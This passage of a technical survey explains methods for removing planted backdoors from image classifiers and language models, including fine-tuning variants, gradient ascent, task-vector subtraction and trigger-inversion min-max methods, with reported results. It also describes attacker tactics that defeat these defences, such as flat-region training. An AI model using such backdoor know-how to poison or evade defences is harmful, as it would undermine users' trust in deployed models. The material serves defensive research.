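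Moving away from the poisoned weights can strengthen the backdoor, as the two-weight example from the previous section shows. In that example, the clean loss rose by (4a² + 0.1b²)/2 and the trigger's margin was 3 − a − b. Suppose the defender moves as far as possible from the poisoned weights while letting the clean loss rise by at most 0.45. The farthest points are a = 0, b = 3 and a = 0, b = −3, and D3's objective would have the same value at both. The first point reduces the margin to zero and removes the backdoor, but the second doubles the margin to 6.

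In the path experiment, the direction came from fine-tuning, so the results support going further in that direction but are weaker evidence for distance in general. A harder test of the theory is an attack that trains the poisoned weights into a flat region, where H is small. Wei and colleagues tried this attack at three strengths. At the strongest, plain fine-tuning left BadNets with an ASR of 71.24% and Blended with 82.17%, while D3 reduced them to 1.24% and 2.74%. D3 worked where the Taylor argument predicts the least effect, so its success probably depends on something other than that argument.

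### Shifting the features

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied the share of poisoned training images. They assumed the defender had 1,000 clean images, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. When at least 10% of the training data were poisoned, plain fine-tuning worked against the BadNets, Blended and SSBA attacks, as did linear probing, which trains only the last layer. At 5% and below, both methods generally failed. With 1% of the data poisoned, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 99.83% after plain fine-tuning.

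A backdoor is harder to remove when less of the training data is poisoned. In plots of the features that the network computes just before its last layer, images with the Blended trigger formed a separate group from genuine images of the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%, so a change in the last layer could separate them. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together. If a triggered ship and a real aeroplane have nearly the same features, no last layer can label one "ship" and the other "aeroplane". The earlier layers must change, and plain fine-tuning changes them too little.

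To force a change, Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights. In one version, called FT-init, they then trained the whole network. In the other, FE-tuning, they froze the random last layer and trained only the layers before it. Their full method, feature shift tuning or FST, also starts with a random last layer but trains everything on this objective:

minimise clean loss + α · ⟨w, w_orig⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_orig‖

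Here w is the vector of weights in the last layer, and w_orig is the corresponding vector in the poisoned model. The inner product ⟨w, w_orig⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The constraint on the norm stops the method from lowering the inner product without limit by making w larger.

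The table averages results over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. The fourth attack poisons images without changing their labels.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Linear probing | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| FT-init | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| FE-tuning | 91.81% | 15.11% |
| FST | 93.30% | 0.36% |

FE-tuning removes most of the backdoor but loses accuracy because the last layer stays random. FST retrains that layer on the clean task while keeping its weights away from their old values. It needed only ten epochs on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate was still below 2% with 50 clean images. Clean accuracy fell more on Tiny ImageNet, by about 5.5 points for a larger pre-trained network.

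FST's penalty is closely related to D3's distance. For two lists of the same norm C,

‖w − w_orig‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_orig⟩

so a smaller inner product is the same thing as a larger distance. The methods differ in how they protect the clean task. FST always includes the clean loss in its gradient, whereas D3 ignores it once it is below ε.

This relationship suggests why both methods work. In the extreme case, every weight in the last layer changes sign. Features that used to raise the logit for "ship" now lower it, so the clean loss becomes large. The clean images then supply a strong gradient for rebuilding the features of ships, cars and frogs, but none for rebuilding the link between the white square and "aeroplane". That link can still survive if the trigger's features change together with those of real aeroplanes, but Min and colleagues found that FST separated the two groups. They also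 tested an attack designed to keep the groups mixed, and its ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.03% to 1.37%.

However, the choice of layer depends on the network. VGG19 ends with several linear layers, and FST failed on it until the researchers applied the method to all of those layers.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Another way to escape the poisoned weights is to make the clean gradient larger. Zhu and colleagues do this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change. Their version, FT-SAM, solves a min-max problem:

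minimise over θ: the largest clean loss at θ + δ, over all allowed changes δ

FT-SAM divides each change δ_i by the size of its weight θ_i and requires the square root of the sum of the squared results to be at most ρ. Large weights can therefore change more than small ones. This rule was chosen because neurons with large weights had been found to tend to respond most to the trigger.

Each training step has four parts:

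1. Compute the gradient g of the clean loss at the current weights, using one batch of clean images.
2. Find the change that raises the clean loss most, treating the loss as a straight line. For each weight this is δ_i = ρ · θ_i² · g_i / √(sum of θ_j² · g_j²).
3. Compute the gradient again at the changed weights, θ + δ.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary gradient descent step with the second gradient.

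With weights of 2 and 0.1, a gradient of 0.01 for each, and ρ = 0.5, the first weight moves by about 1.0, half its value, and the second by 0.0025, a fortieth of its value. If the curvature for the first weight is 4, its gradient at the new point is about 0.01 + 4 × 1.0, or roughly 400 times the original. A model that was almost stationary under plain fine-tuning now changes quickly, especially in its large weights. In a real network, the limit applies to millions of weights together, so the individual changes are far smaller.

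On CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks from 95.71% to 2.47%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it only to 38.81%. FT-SAM's average clean accuracy was 92.10%. With only 500 clean images, its ASR stayed below 5% for every attack. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR from 89.64% to 1.16%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%.

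Later tests were less favourable. Min and colleagues wrote a simplified version, because the original code was not yet public, and found that ρ = 2, the published value for CIFAR-10, was too small to remove the backdoors. Even with ρ = 8, the average ASR was 22.09% at poisoning rates of 5% and below. Wei and colleagues found that FT-SAM left an ASR of 11.61% for Blended in their standard test. This rose to as much as 91.93%, higher than after plain fine-tuning, when the attacker had trained the model into a flat region. This weakness is to be expected, because the second gradient is large only if the clean loss is sharply curved, and an attacker can train the model so that it is not.

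### Learning rate and number of steps

Plain fine-tuning can also move far from the poisoned weights if its steps are large enough. With learning rate η and gradient norm at most G, N steps of gradient descent move the weights by at most η · N · G. When G is small, the defender can compensate by raising the learning rate or taking more steps.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) compared several learning rates in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. At 0.0001, the attack success rate (ASR) was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001, it declined gradually over that period, and at 0.1 the backdoor disappeared within one epoch. The higher learning rates also reduced clean accuracy.

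Curvature may explain why a high learning rate η works so fast. If the clean loss near its minimum is ½ha², where h is the curvature and a is one weight's distance from the minimum, a gradient descent step changes a to (1 − ηh)a. When ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it. The model then leaves that minimum and moves until it reaches a flatter one.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) measured the largest curvature of the clean loss before and after fine-tuning in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*. For a BadNets model it was 573.8 before fine-tuning, which makes any rate above about 0.0035 unstable by this simple rule. Fine-tuning the whole network at a rate of 0.01 on about 1% of the training data reduced the largest curvature to 4.42 and ASR from 100% to 4.87%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 92.96% to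 85.92%. When they trained only the last layer with ordinary gradient descent, the curvature was still 556.1 and ASR 98.27%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the threshold also depends on random batches and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. It is consistent with the flat-region attack, which helps the backdoor survive by making higher rates stable.

Fine-tuning can give very different results even with the same learning rate and number of epochs. With the same network design, 1% clean data, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 epochs, Karim and colleagues reduced the ASR of their Blended model to 4.77%, with clean accuracy of 87.61%. Zhu and colleagues were left with an ASR of 87.98% and clean accuracy of 92.09%. They used batches of 256 images, so each pass through 500 images took only two steps, or 200 in all. Smaller batches would have given many more steps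 in the same number of epochs, which could explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap when they used BackdoorBench's fine-tuning settings in two set-ups. Fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor from all eleven models in one set-up but from only one of eight in the other, which used a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate.

Sha and colleagues' super-fine-tuning alternates between high learning rates, which are meant to dislodge the backdoor, and low ones, which let clean accuracy recover. For about ten epochs, the rate repeatedly rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After that it moves between 0.0003 and 0.001. With the full clean training set, this reduced the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy of about 94%. With a tenth of the data, ASR remained at 95.4%. Raising the peak rate to 0.3 generally removed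 the backdoors even with so little data, but on this model it lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose the learning rate without seeing its effect on ASR. *When the World Lies* (2026) gives an example from outside image classification, with a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The agent learns its behaviour from those predictions. After the model was fine-tuned at a rate of 0.0001, an agent trained on it scored 952.1 without the trigger and 16.9 with it. At 0.003, the scores were 647.8 and 669.5, so the trigger no longer did any harm, but that rate also badly damaged a never-poisoned model. A defender who could see only the scores without the trigger would have chosen the lower rate and kept the backdoor.

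## Gradient ascent on triggered examples and its alternatives

A defender who has flagged triggered examples, or who knows the trigger and can add it to clean images, can compute the backdoor loss, which is unavailable in clean fine-tuning. The simplest way to use this loss is gradient ascent, which updates the weights to increase it. Defenders usually combine the ascent with gradient descent on clean data, which gives the earlier objective of clean loss minus backdoor loss.

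### The push on each logit

A classifier converts its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j))

If t is the target label, the backdoor loss on one image is

−ln p_t = −z_t + ln(sum over all classes j of exp(z_j))

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_k is p_k. The first term adds −1 only for the target, so the derivative is p_t − 1 for the target's logit and p_k for every other logit, as stated earlier.

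Suppose a backdoored model gives a ship with the white square a probability of 0.98 for aeroplane, 0.015 for frog and 0.005 for ship. One ascent step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the aeroplane logit by 0.02 and raises the frog logit by 0.015 and the ship logit by 0.005. Frog is also a wrong class, but its logit rises three times as much as the logit for ship, the true class.

The gap then widens, because whenever a class's probability rises, the next step raises its logit by more. The table shows the result of repeating the step on these three logits.

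| Steps taken | Aeroplane | Frog | Ship | Next change in the aeroplane logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.005 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.022 | 0.007 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 0.947 | 0.043 | 0.010 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 0.771 | 0.204 | 0.025 | −0.23 |
| 33 | 0.353 | 0.613 | 0.033 | −0.65 |
| 36 | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.005 | −1.00 |

After 36 steps, the attack fails on this image, but the model classifies the ship as a frog with 99% confidence. The probability of the true class never rises above about 3%.

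In a real network, gradient ascent changes weights that many images share instead of adjusting each image's logits separately, and this can help. If the square works by adding a large amount to the aeroplane logit, ascent may shrink that addition, leaving the ship's own features to decide the label. The logit calculation shows only that the backdoor loss doesn't favour this outcome over a new wrong label.

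### Trigger shifting

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) named trigger shifting and analysed it for text classifiers in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. When there are several classes, gradient ascent spreads the target class's lost probability over the others. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trigger will then become associated with one particular class among them, because gradient steps follow the steepest direction.

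With two classes, raising the loss on one lowers it on the other. Shifting is also easy to miss. Suppose the trigger makes a sentiment classifier label negative reviews positive. Ascent pushes triggered reviews towards "negative". The ASR is measured only on negative reviews, so it falls even if the trigger now makes the classifier label positive reviews negative. Zhao and colleagues therefore put the trigger into test texts from all classes and measure accuracy on the whole set.

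### No stopping point

The last column of the table shows why ascent is hard to control. The push on the target logit is 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, so it is weakest when the backdoor is strongest. The first 20 steps reduce the probability of aeroplane by about three percentage points, while the last six reduce it from 0.771 to 0.004. A defender who raises the learning rate because nothing seems to be happening will enter the fast phase with steps that are too large.

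Gradient ascent keeps changing the logits after the backdoor is gone. After step 36, each step lowers the aeroplane logit by almost 1 and raises the frog logit by almost 1. The predicted class stays the same, but the backdoor loss rises by about 2 per step. The backdoor loss has no upper limit and the clean loss cannot fall below zero, so a step that damages the clean task can always improve the combined objective, as long as it raises the backdoor loss by more than the clean loss.

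*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same instability in language models trained to forget chosen data. It proposes reducing the instability with label smoothing, which replaces all-or-nothing labels with softer ones.

How much clean accuracy suffers also depends on how much the triggered and clean examples have in common. *Ascent Fails to Forget* attributes many failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the data to forget and the data to retain. If the forget set is a random sample, making a model worse on it inevitably makes the model worse on test data too. Triggered images are an easier case because the white square distinguishes them from clean ones. But a triggered image of a ship shares 1,015 of its 1,024 pixels with the clean version, and the backdoor may depend on weights that the model also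 uses to recognise real aeroplanes.

*UPGP* tackles this overlap by changing the direction of each step. It measures the conflict as the inner product of the gradients on normal and backdoor samples, and then removes the part of the unlearning gradient that lies along the clean gradient. If g_b is the unlearning gradient and g_c the clean one, a projection of this kind is

g_b − (g_b · g_c / g_c · g_c) g_c

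A very small step in the projected direction leaves the clean loss unchanged, but a longer step can change it because of the loss's curvature. Across six attack scenarios and two network designs, the method lowered the average ASR by 96.34 percentage points and raised triggered accuracy by 83.68 points, so the repaired models must have assigned most triggered images their true labels.

### Relabelling triggered examples

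A defender who knows the true labels of the triggered examples can minimise the loss on those labels instead. For the triggered ship, one descent step on the loss for "ship" raises the ship logit by 0.995 and lowers the aeroplane logit by 0.98 and the frog logit by 0.015. With the same learning rate as before, ship becomes the most probable class after three steps. The updates shrink as the probability of ship approaches 1, so relabelling starts fast and slows down, whereas gradient ascent starts slowly and speeds up.

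The difficulty is getting the correct labels. If a detector flags poisoned training images that are falsely labelled "aeroplane", someone must work out what each one shows. Gradient ascent can use the false labels as they are. A defender who knows the trigger can avoid relabelling by adding it to clean images, which already have correct labels.

Relabelling can also fail when the defender has the wrong trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tests relabelling with alternative triggers, which differ from the attacker's original and are found in the backdoored model by a search method called FGA. The experiment fine-tuned models on correctly labelled images containing these triggers. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended with two network designs. For Input-aware, it fell to near chance on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100.

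The paper's explanation is that many patterns can activate the same backdoor, so the search can still find others after one is suppressed. That would explain new triggers, but it doesn't readily explain why the trigger used in the fine-tuning survived, since ordinary training on correct labels should at least suppress that one. The fine-tuning may have been too short or too weak. If so, the result is weaker evidence against relabelling with the attacker's own trigger.

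### Controlling the ascent

Robust gradient ascent (RGA), the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, keeps the ascent but limits it. Its objective has three parts:

- an ascent term on the poisoned examples, with a penalty that reduces its strength as unlearning proceeds
- the usual loss on clean data
- a term that keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model

The decaying strength counteracts the growth of 1 − p. It should also reduce trigger shifting, because once ascent has removed the trigger's effect on the target label, further ascent can only build a new association. But the gradient still favours the most probable wrong class, so RGA depends on stopping in time. It also requires a clean base model, which a defender might have if the backdoor entered when someone fine-tuned a public model. Zhao and colleagues report that RGA removed backdoors while preserving performance.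 They tested it on BERT and DistilBERT, two small language models often used for classification, and on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from research on teaching language models to prefer some answers to others. It treats the target label on a triggered input as an answer to avoid, instead of raising the loss on it without limit. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* describes NPO as more stable than plain ascent and less likely to collapse the model.

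NPO can still shift a trigger. In that paper's tests, a sentence structure triggered a film-review backdoor in LLaMA-2. After NPO, the ASR was only 5.96%, but triggered accuracy was 66.89%, compared with 78.99% for an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned. About half of the test reviews were positive, so these averages imply that the model labelled roughly 60% of the triggered positive reviews negative. Triggered accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 14 points across the three training runs, so the shift was probably much worse in some runs than in others.

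### Making the trigger irrelevant

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU) replaces ascent with the prediction-difference penalty. For each clean text x, it creates a second version x′ with the trigger inserted, and it weights its four terms as follows:

clean loss + 1.0 · prediction difference + 0.1 · representation difference + 0.05 · squared distance from the poisoned weights

The prediction difference is the two-way KL divergence. The representation difference is 1 − cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are the vectors that the network computes for the two texts before classifying them, and it is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. The last term anchors the weights, and without it the ASR rose sharply in the paper's tests. The three coefficients were the same in every experiment.

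Pinsker's inequality also implies that, at a divergence of 0.02, no class's probability can change by more than ten percentage points, so the trigger cannot change the label if the most probable class leads the next by more than 20 points. But an average divergence of 0.02 does not guarantee this for every text. The divergence could be 2 on one text in a hundred and zero on the rest, and a divergence of 2 is large enough to change the label.

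The experiments cover 45 configurations: five language models, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger (rare tokens, a fixed phrase and a sentence structure). For each configuration, the paper compares TICU with the strongest of three alternatives. That was RGA in 38 configurations and NPO in the other seven; plain gradient ascent was never the strongest. The main measure is the absolute difference in triggered accuracy between the repaired model and a twin retrained without poisoning. TICU came closer to the twin in 30 of the 45 configurations.

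This table gives five of them, with all figures in per cent. The hate-speech task uses social media posts, and the news task has four topics.

| Model, task and trigger | TICU: ASR / triggered accuracy | Strongest alternative: ASR / triggered accuracy | Twin's triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, film reviews, structure | 19.96 / 79.35 | NPO: 5.96 / 66.89 | 78.99 |
| Qwen2, film reviews, phrase | 6.36 / 93.74 | RGA: 3.25 / 91.39 | 94.01 |
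| Qwen2, hate speech, structure | 56.96 / 70.95 | RGA: 46.93 / 74.02 | 74.00 |
| BERT, news, structure | 20.00 / 80.60 | NPO: 18.22 / 77.43 | 78.26 |
| Mistral, news, structure | 69.07 / 46.80 | RGA: 68.55 / 45.92 | 78.50 |

In 21 of the 30 wins, TICU was less than one percentage point closer to the twin than its competitor was. The wins include the Mistral result in the last row, where both methods left most of the backdoor in place.

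However, five of the 15 losses arise only because the measure penalises a model for being more accurate than the twin. For BERT on news, for example, TICU classified more triggered texts correctly than NPO did, but its accuracy was further above the twin's than NPO's was below it. Judged by triggered accuracy alone, TICU did better in 35 of the 45 configurations. The loss for Qwen2 on hate speech is real, since RGA almost matched the twin and TICU was three points below the twin.

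TICU does worse on ASR, where it beat the strongest alternative in only 17 configurations. This is partly because ascent can push the ASR below that of a clean model by making the target label less likely when the trigger is present. A high ASR also doesn't always mean that a backdoor remains. For BERT on hate speech with the structural trigger, TICU left an ASR of 47.55%, but its triggered accuracy of 74.65% was almost the same as the twin's 74.77%. Rewriting the posts into an unusual structure probably confuses clean classifiers too. At least one published ASR is probably a misprint. For DistilBERT on hate speech with a phrase trigger, the paper reports an ASR of 60.30% and a triggered accuracy of 95.29%, which can't both be right when half the test posts are outside the target class.

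These results also depend on the detector, CUBE. The defender in the experiments doesn't know which training texts carry the trigger, so CUBE looks for small, compact clusters in the model's internal representations and flags the texts in them. TICU then estimates the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common among the flagged texts. If CUBE misses poisoned texts or flags clean ones, TICU may train the model to ignore the wrong pattern. The paper doesn't measure how often CUBE is right or test TICU with the true poisoned texts, so it is unclear whether detection or repair failed in cases like Mistral on news.

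### Subtracting the backdoor

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, start by making the backdoor stronger. They work with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes. Their method, TBAR, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the backdoored model, with weights θ_b, on a small set of triggered images with the target label. Call the new weights θ_b+t.
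2. Compute the difference τ = θ_b+t − θ_b. Researchers call a difference of this kind a task vector, because it records how the weights moved to learn one task.
3. Subtract a multiple of it, which gives the repaired weights θ_b − ατ.

The defender tries several values of α and uses a validation set to choose one.

TBAR is equivalent to one step of gradient ascent when its fine-tuning consists of a single gradient descent step. If the learning rate is η and the gradient of the backdoor loss is g, then τ = −ηg and the repaired weights are θ_b + αηg. The methods differ when they take more steps. Gradient ascent recomputes the gradient as the backdoor weakens, so its updates grow and may change direction. TBAR computes its gradients while fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor, so they shrink, and it then moves the weights along one fixed line. The defender chooses how far to move by setting α,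 without further training.

Subtraction preserves clean accuracy only if the trigger's direction has little effect on clean images. Abdelraheem and colleagues call this weight disentanglement, and they tested it by comparing the predictions of models given the clean update, the trigger update or both. The predictions largely agreed over a wide range of scales. This is the favourable case from the curvature calculation, in which a backdoor depends mostly on weights that matter little to the clean task.

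In their first experiments, they poisoned 3% of the training data for each of three image datasets and used 2,000 triggered examples to compute τ. TBAR reduced the average ASR to below 2% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on every dataset, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points. A vector computed on one model could also repair another with the same trigger. The BadNets vector from an ImageNet model lowered the ASR of a model trained on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, from 91.20% to 0.99%, even though the two models had different target labels. Clean accuracy fell by about 5.5 points in this transfer, and by almost 12 points in the same transfer for Blended.

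The comparison with gradient ascent used CLIP models that the researchers backdoored with image–caption pairs. Both methods used 1,500 triggered examples. In a separate test, they used only clean images and a trigger estimated from the model by trigger inversion. The table gives ASR and clean ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for the smaller of two CLIP models.

| Attack | Backdoored | Ascent, true trigger | TBAR, true trigger | Ascent, estimated trigger | TBAR, estimated trigger |
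|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.89 / 7.95 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.41 / 8.30 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 59.92 / 0.01 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 56.92 / 76.40 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 58.71 / 0.04 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 60.22 / 35.67 | 56.85 / 0.64 |

With the true trigger, the two methods each lose one to three points of clean accuracy, and neither is consistently better. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples, reduced accuracy much more, to about 51%.

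TBAR's advantage is that it is less sensitive to when the defender stops training. When Abdelraheem and colleagues gave both methods similar amounts of computation, one or two epochs of gradient ascent could match TBAR, but further epochs often overshot and sharply reduced clean accuracy, as expected from gradient ascent's growing push. TBAR's results stayed steady with longer training.

With an estimated trigger, ascent kept more clean accuracy than TBAR on all three attacks, but it left an ASR of 76.40% for Blended and 35.67% for WaNet. When training continued, ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced accuracy. The accuracy losses in the table are probably smaller because both methods had to stop once clean accuracy fell below a set threshold. TBAR reached an ASR below 1% within that limit.

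The larger CLIP model gave similar results. With the true trigger, both methods brought the ASR below 0.2% for every attack, including BadCLIP, which is optimised for CLIP and still had an ASR of 73.63% after CleanCLIP. With an estimated trigger, ascent left the ASR for Blended almost unchanged at 99.93%, while TBAR lowered it to 1.20%. TBAR was less effective against BadNets, leaving an ASR of 15.28%.

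These comparisons use only clean accuracy and ASR, so they can't rule out trigger shifting for either method. TBAR subtracts a direction found by training the model to raise the target label's probability, and this procedure doesn't specify which label a triggered image should receive instead. The vector also transfers to a model with a different target label, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the vector captures the model's response to the trigger and not just the trigger's link to one class.

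## Finding an unknown trigger and removing it in one min-max problem

A defender who has only the model and some clean images must find the trigger before training the model to ignore it. Gradient descent can also find the trigger if the defender holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an input pattern.

Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a two-stage method in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It represents a trigger by a pattern p and a mask m, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and set how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

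triggered image = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For the white square, m is 1 on nine pixels and 0 elsewhere, and p is white on those nine. The defender solves the following problem once for each class t:

minimise over m and p: average of ℓ(f_θ(triggered image), t) + λ · (sum of the values in m)

The first term favours patterns that make the model assign label t to every clean image. The second penalises large masks. Without this penalty, the search could succeed for "aeroplane" in any model by covering each image with a picture of an aeroplane. The penalty pushes the search towards the smallest pattern that works, which is much smaller in a backdoored model than in a clean one.

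The defender then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose the ten searches return a mask size of 9 for "aeroplane" and 78, 85, 90, 94, 97, 101, 104, 110 and 121 for the other classes (invented numbers). The median is 95.5, and the median distance from it is 9.5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 gives 14.1, a unit comparable to a standard deviation. "Aeroplane" is 6.1 units below the median, and the next farthest class is 1.8 units away. Neural Cleanse flags classes more than 2 units below the median. To repair the model, it adds the recovered trigger to some clean images, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes.

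The outlier test fails if the attacker targets most classes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each image's predicted label to the next class on the list, so the model classifies ships with the white square as trucks, and trucks with it as aeroplanes. No small pattern then sends every image to the same label, so no mask stands out. When Zeng and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on such a model, the ASR fell only from 85.02% to 82.88%. The test can also miss a trigger that covers the whole image. Wei and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse left a Blended model's clean accuracy and ASR unchanged, presumably because it flagged no class.

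### Searching among words

The search is harder in text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient reaches the embedding but can't pass through the lookup that selected it. A defender could adjust the embedding directly, but the result usually wouldn't match any token.

Shen and colleagues replace the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of all of them, 30,522 in the case of BERT. Each token j has an adjustable score w_j, and a softmax with an added temperature T gives its weight in the mixture:

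α_j = exp(w_j / T) / (sum over all tokens k of exp(w_k / T))

The weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent works again. The temperature T controls how even the weights are. With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the first has a weight of 67% at T = 1 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1.

When the temperature T is high, the search easily finds mixtures that fool the model but correspond to no real token. Lowering T leads it to real tokens, but it often gets stuck on ones that don't activate the backdoor. The method, dynamic bound-scaling, therefore starts with a high T and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a threshold, it halves T. Otherwise it multiplies T by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores to help the search get unstuck. It accepts a trigger only when each position holds a single token and the loss is still small.

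This check assumes that the attacker trained the model to a very low loss on the true trigger. Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who avoids such a low loss by ignoring any backdoor loss below 1 during training. Their method then distinguished backdoored from clean models only 55% to 65% of the time, but the attack also weakened, with an attack success rate of 43% to 53%.

They tested removal with the recovered triggers on 60 models. In sentiment analysis, the ASR fell from 98.0% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 90.9% to 89.2%. In question answering, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 9.1% and clean accuracy from 72.7% to 72.0%. They also detected sentence-structure backdoors with 95% accuracy, but didn't test whether unlearning a recovered string of words removes them.

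A pre-trained language model may have no labels to search for, because the user adds the classification task later. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which the trigger makes the model produce a fixed internal representation, and this link survives fine-tuning. In a clean BERT model, adding a trigger word barely changed a text's representation, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the two versions. In a backdoored model the similarity was 0.08, and different texts with the same trigger had almost identical representations, with a similarity of 0.99.

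Patronus searches for words with this effect. It inserts several candidate words into clean texts and computes a loss that is low when texts with the same candidate have similar representations and texts with different candidates don't. To replace a candidate t with another word w, it estimates the change in this loss as

(e_w − e_t) · gradient at e_t

where e_w and e_t are the two embeddings. One gradient gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary, and the method picks the replacement with the largest predicted fall. The search therefore always uses real words, but it relies on a straight-line approximation that may be poor for words with distant embeddings.

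To repair the model before anyone fine-tunes it, Patronus minimises

distance between triggered and clean representations + λ · distance between new and original clean representations

with both distances squared. The original representations come from a frozen copy of the backdoored model, so the second term protects its ordinary behaviour. For one attack on BERT, this reduced the ASR on film reviews from 99.55% to 8.96%, close to the clean model's 8.02%, and accuracy fell by only 0.12 points. On a dataset of offensive posts the ASR was still 45.56%, compared with 30.90% for a clean model. When the defender instead used the recovered triggers with true labels while fine-tuning for that task, the ASR fell to 31.11%.

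### One perturbation for all inputs

Neural Cleanse, dynamic bound-scaling and Patronus all search first and repair afterwards. But changing the weights also changes which pattern is most harmful, so a trigger found in the original model may no longer be the worst one after a few steps of repair. Zeng and colleagues combine the two stages in one min-max problem. Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss on clean images when the same change δ is added to all of them:

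H(δ, θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

minimise over θ: the largest H(δ, θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

The inner problem finds the pattern that does most to stop the model from predicting the true label y. The outer problem trains the model to predict y despite that pattern. The defender doesn't need to search each class separately, and an all-to-all trigger raises the loss on y just as a single-target one does.

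C limits the norm ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In most experiments C is 10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On a mid-grey image, the white square changes 27 values (nine pixels in three colours) by 0.5 each, which gives a norm of 2.6. A pattern could change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.18 each and stay within the limit.

Ordinary adversarial training has a similar objective, but it chooses a separate δ for each image. A small change designed for one image, called an adversarial perturbation, can fool almost any classifier, including the same model trained on clean data. Training against such changes therefore constrains the model in ways unrelated to a backdoor. A single pattern that fools the model on every image is harder to find unless there is a backdoor. For the same limit C, the worst shared pattern can never raise the average loss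 more than the worst separate patterns, so resisting a shared pattern is a weaker requirement.

Two pruning methods described by Dunnett and colleagues use the same min-max form to learn a mask over the network's filters instead of new weights.

### The implicit hypergradient

The obvious algorithm alternates between finding a bad δ for the current weights and taking a gradient descent step on the weights with δ held fixed. Zeng and colleagues ran it 20 times on a BadNets model. The ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the runs differed widely. One reason was that they found the shared pattern with an existing method that adds up patterns computed for individual images, and these patterns can cancel each other out.

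The other reason is that δ depends on the weights. By the chain rule, the full gradient with respect to θ is

∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

Simple alternation uses only the first term. This is correct at an exact maximum inside the norm limit, where ∂H/∂δ, and therefore the second term, is zero. In practice the search stops after a few steps, before reaching the maximum, so the second term matters.

Their algorithm, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning or I-BAU, estimates it. Each round has five steps:

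1. Set δ to zero.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take several gradient ascent steps on δ, keeping its norm within C.
3. Compute ∂H/∂θ and ∂H/∂δ at the resulting pattern.
4. Estimate ∂δ/∂θ, the rate at which the worst pattern would move if the weights changed.
5. Combine these into the full gradient, called the implicit hypergradient, and take a gradient descent step on the weights.

The estimate in step 4 comes from the implicit function theorem. At the worst pattern, ∂H/∂δ = 0, and this must stay true as the weights change. Differentiating the equation with respect to θ gives

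(∂²H/∂δ²) · (∂δ/∂θ) + ∂²H/∂δ∂θ = 0

and therefore

∂δ/∂θ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

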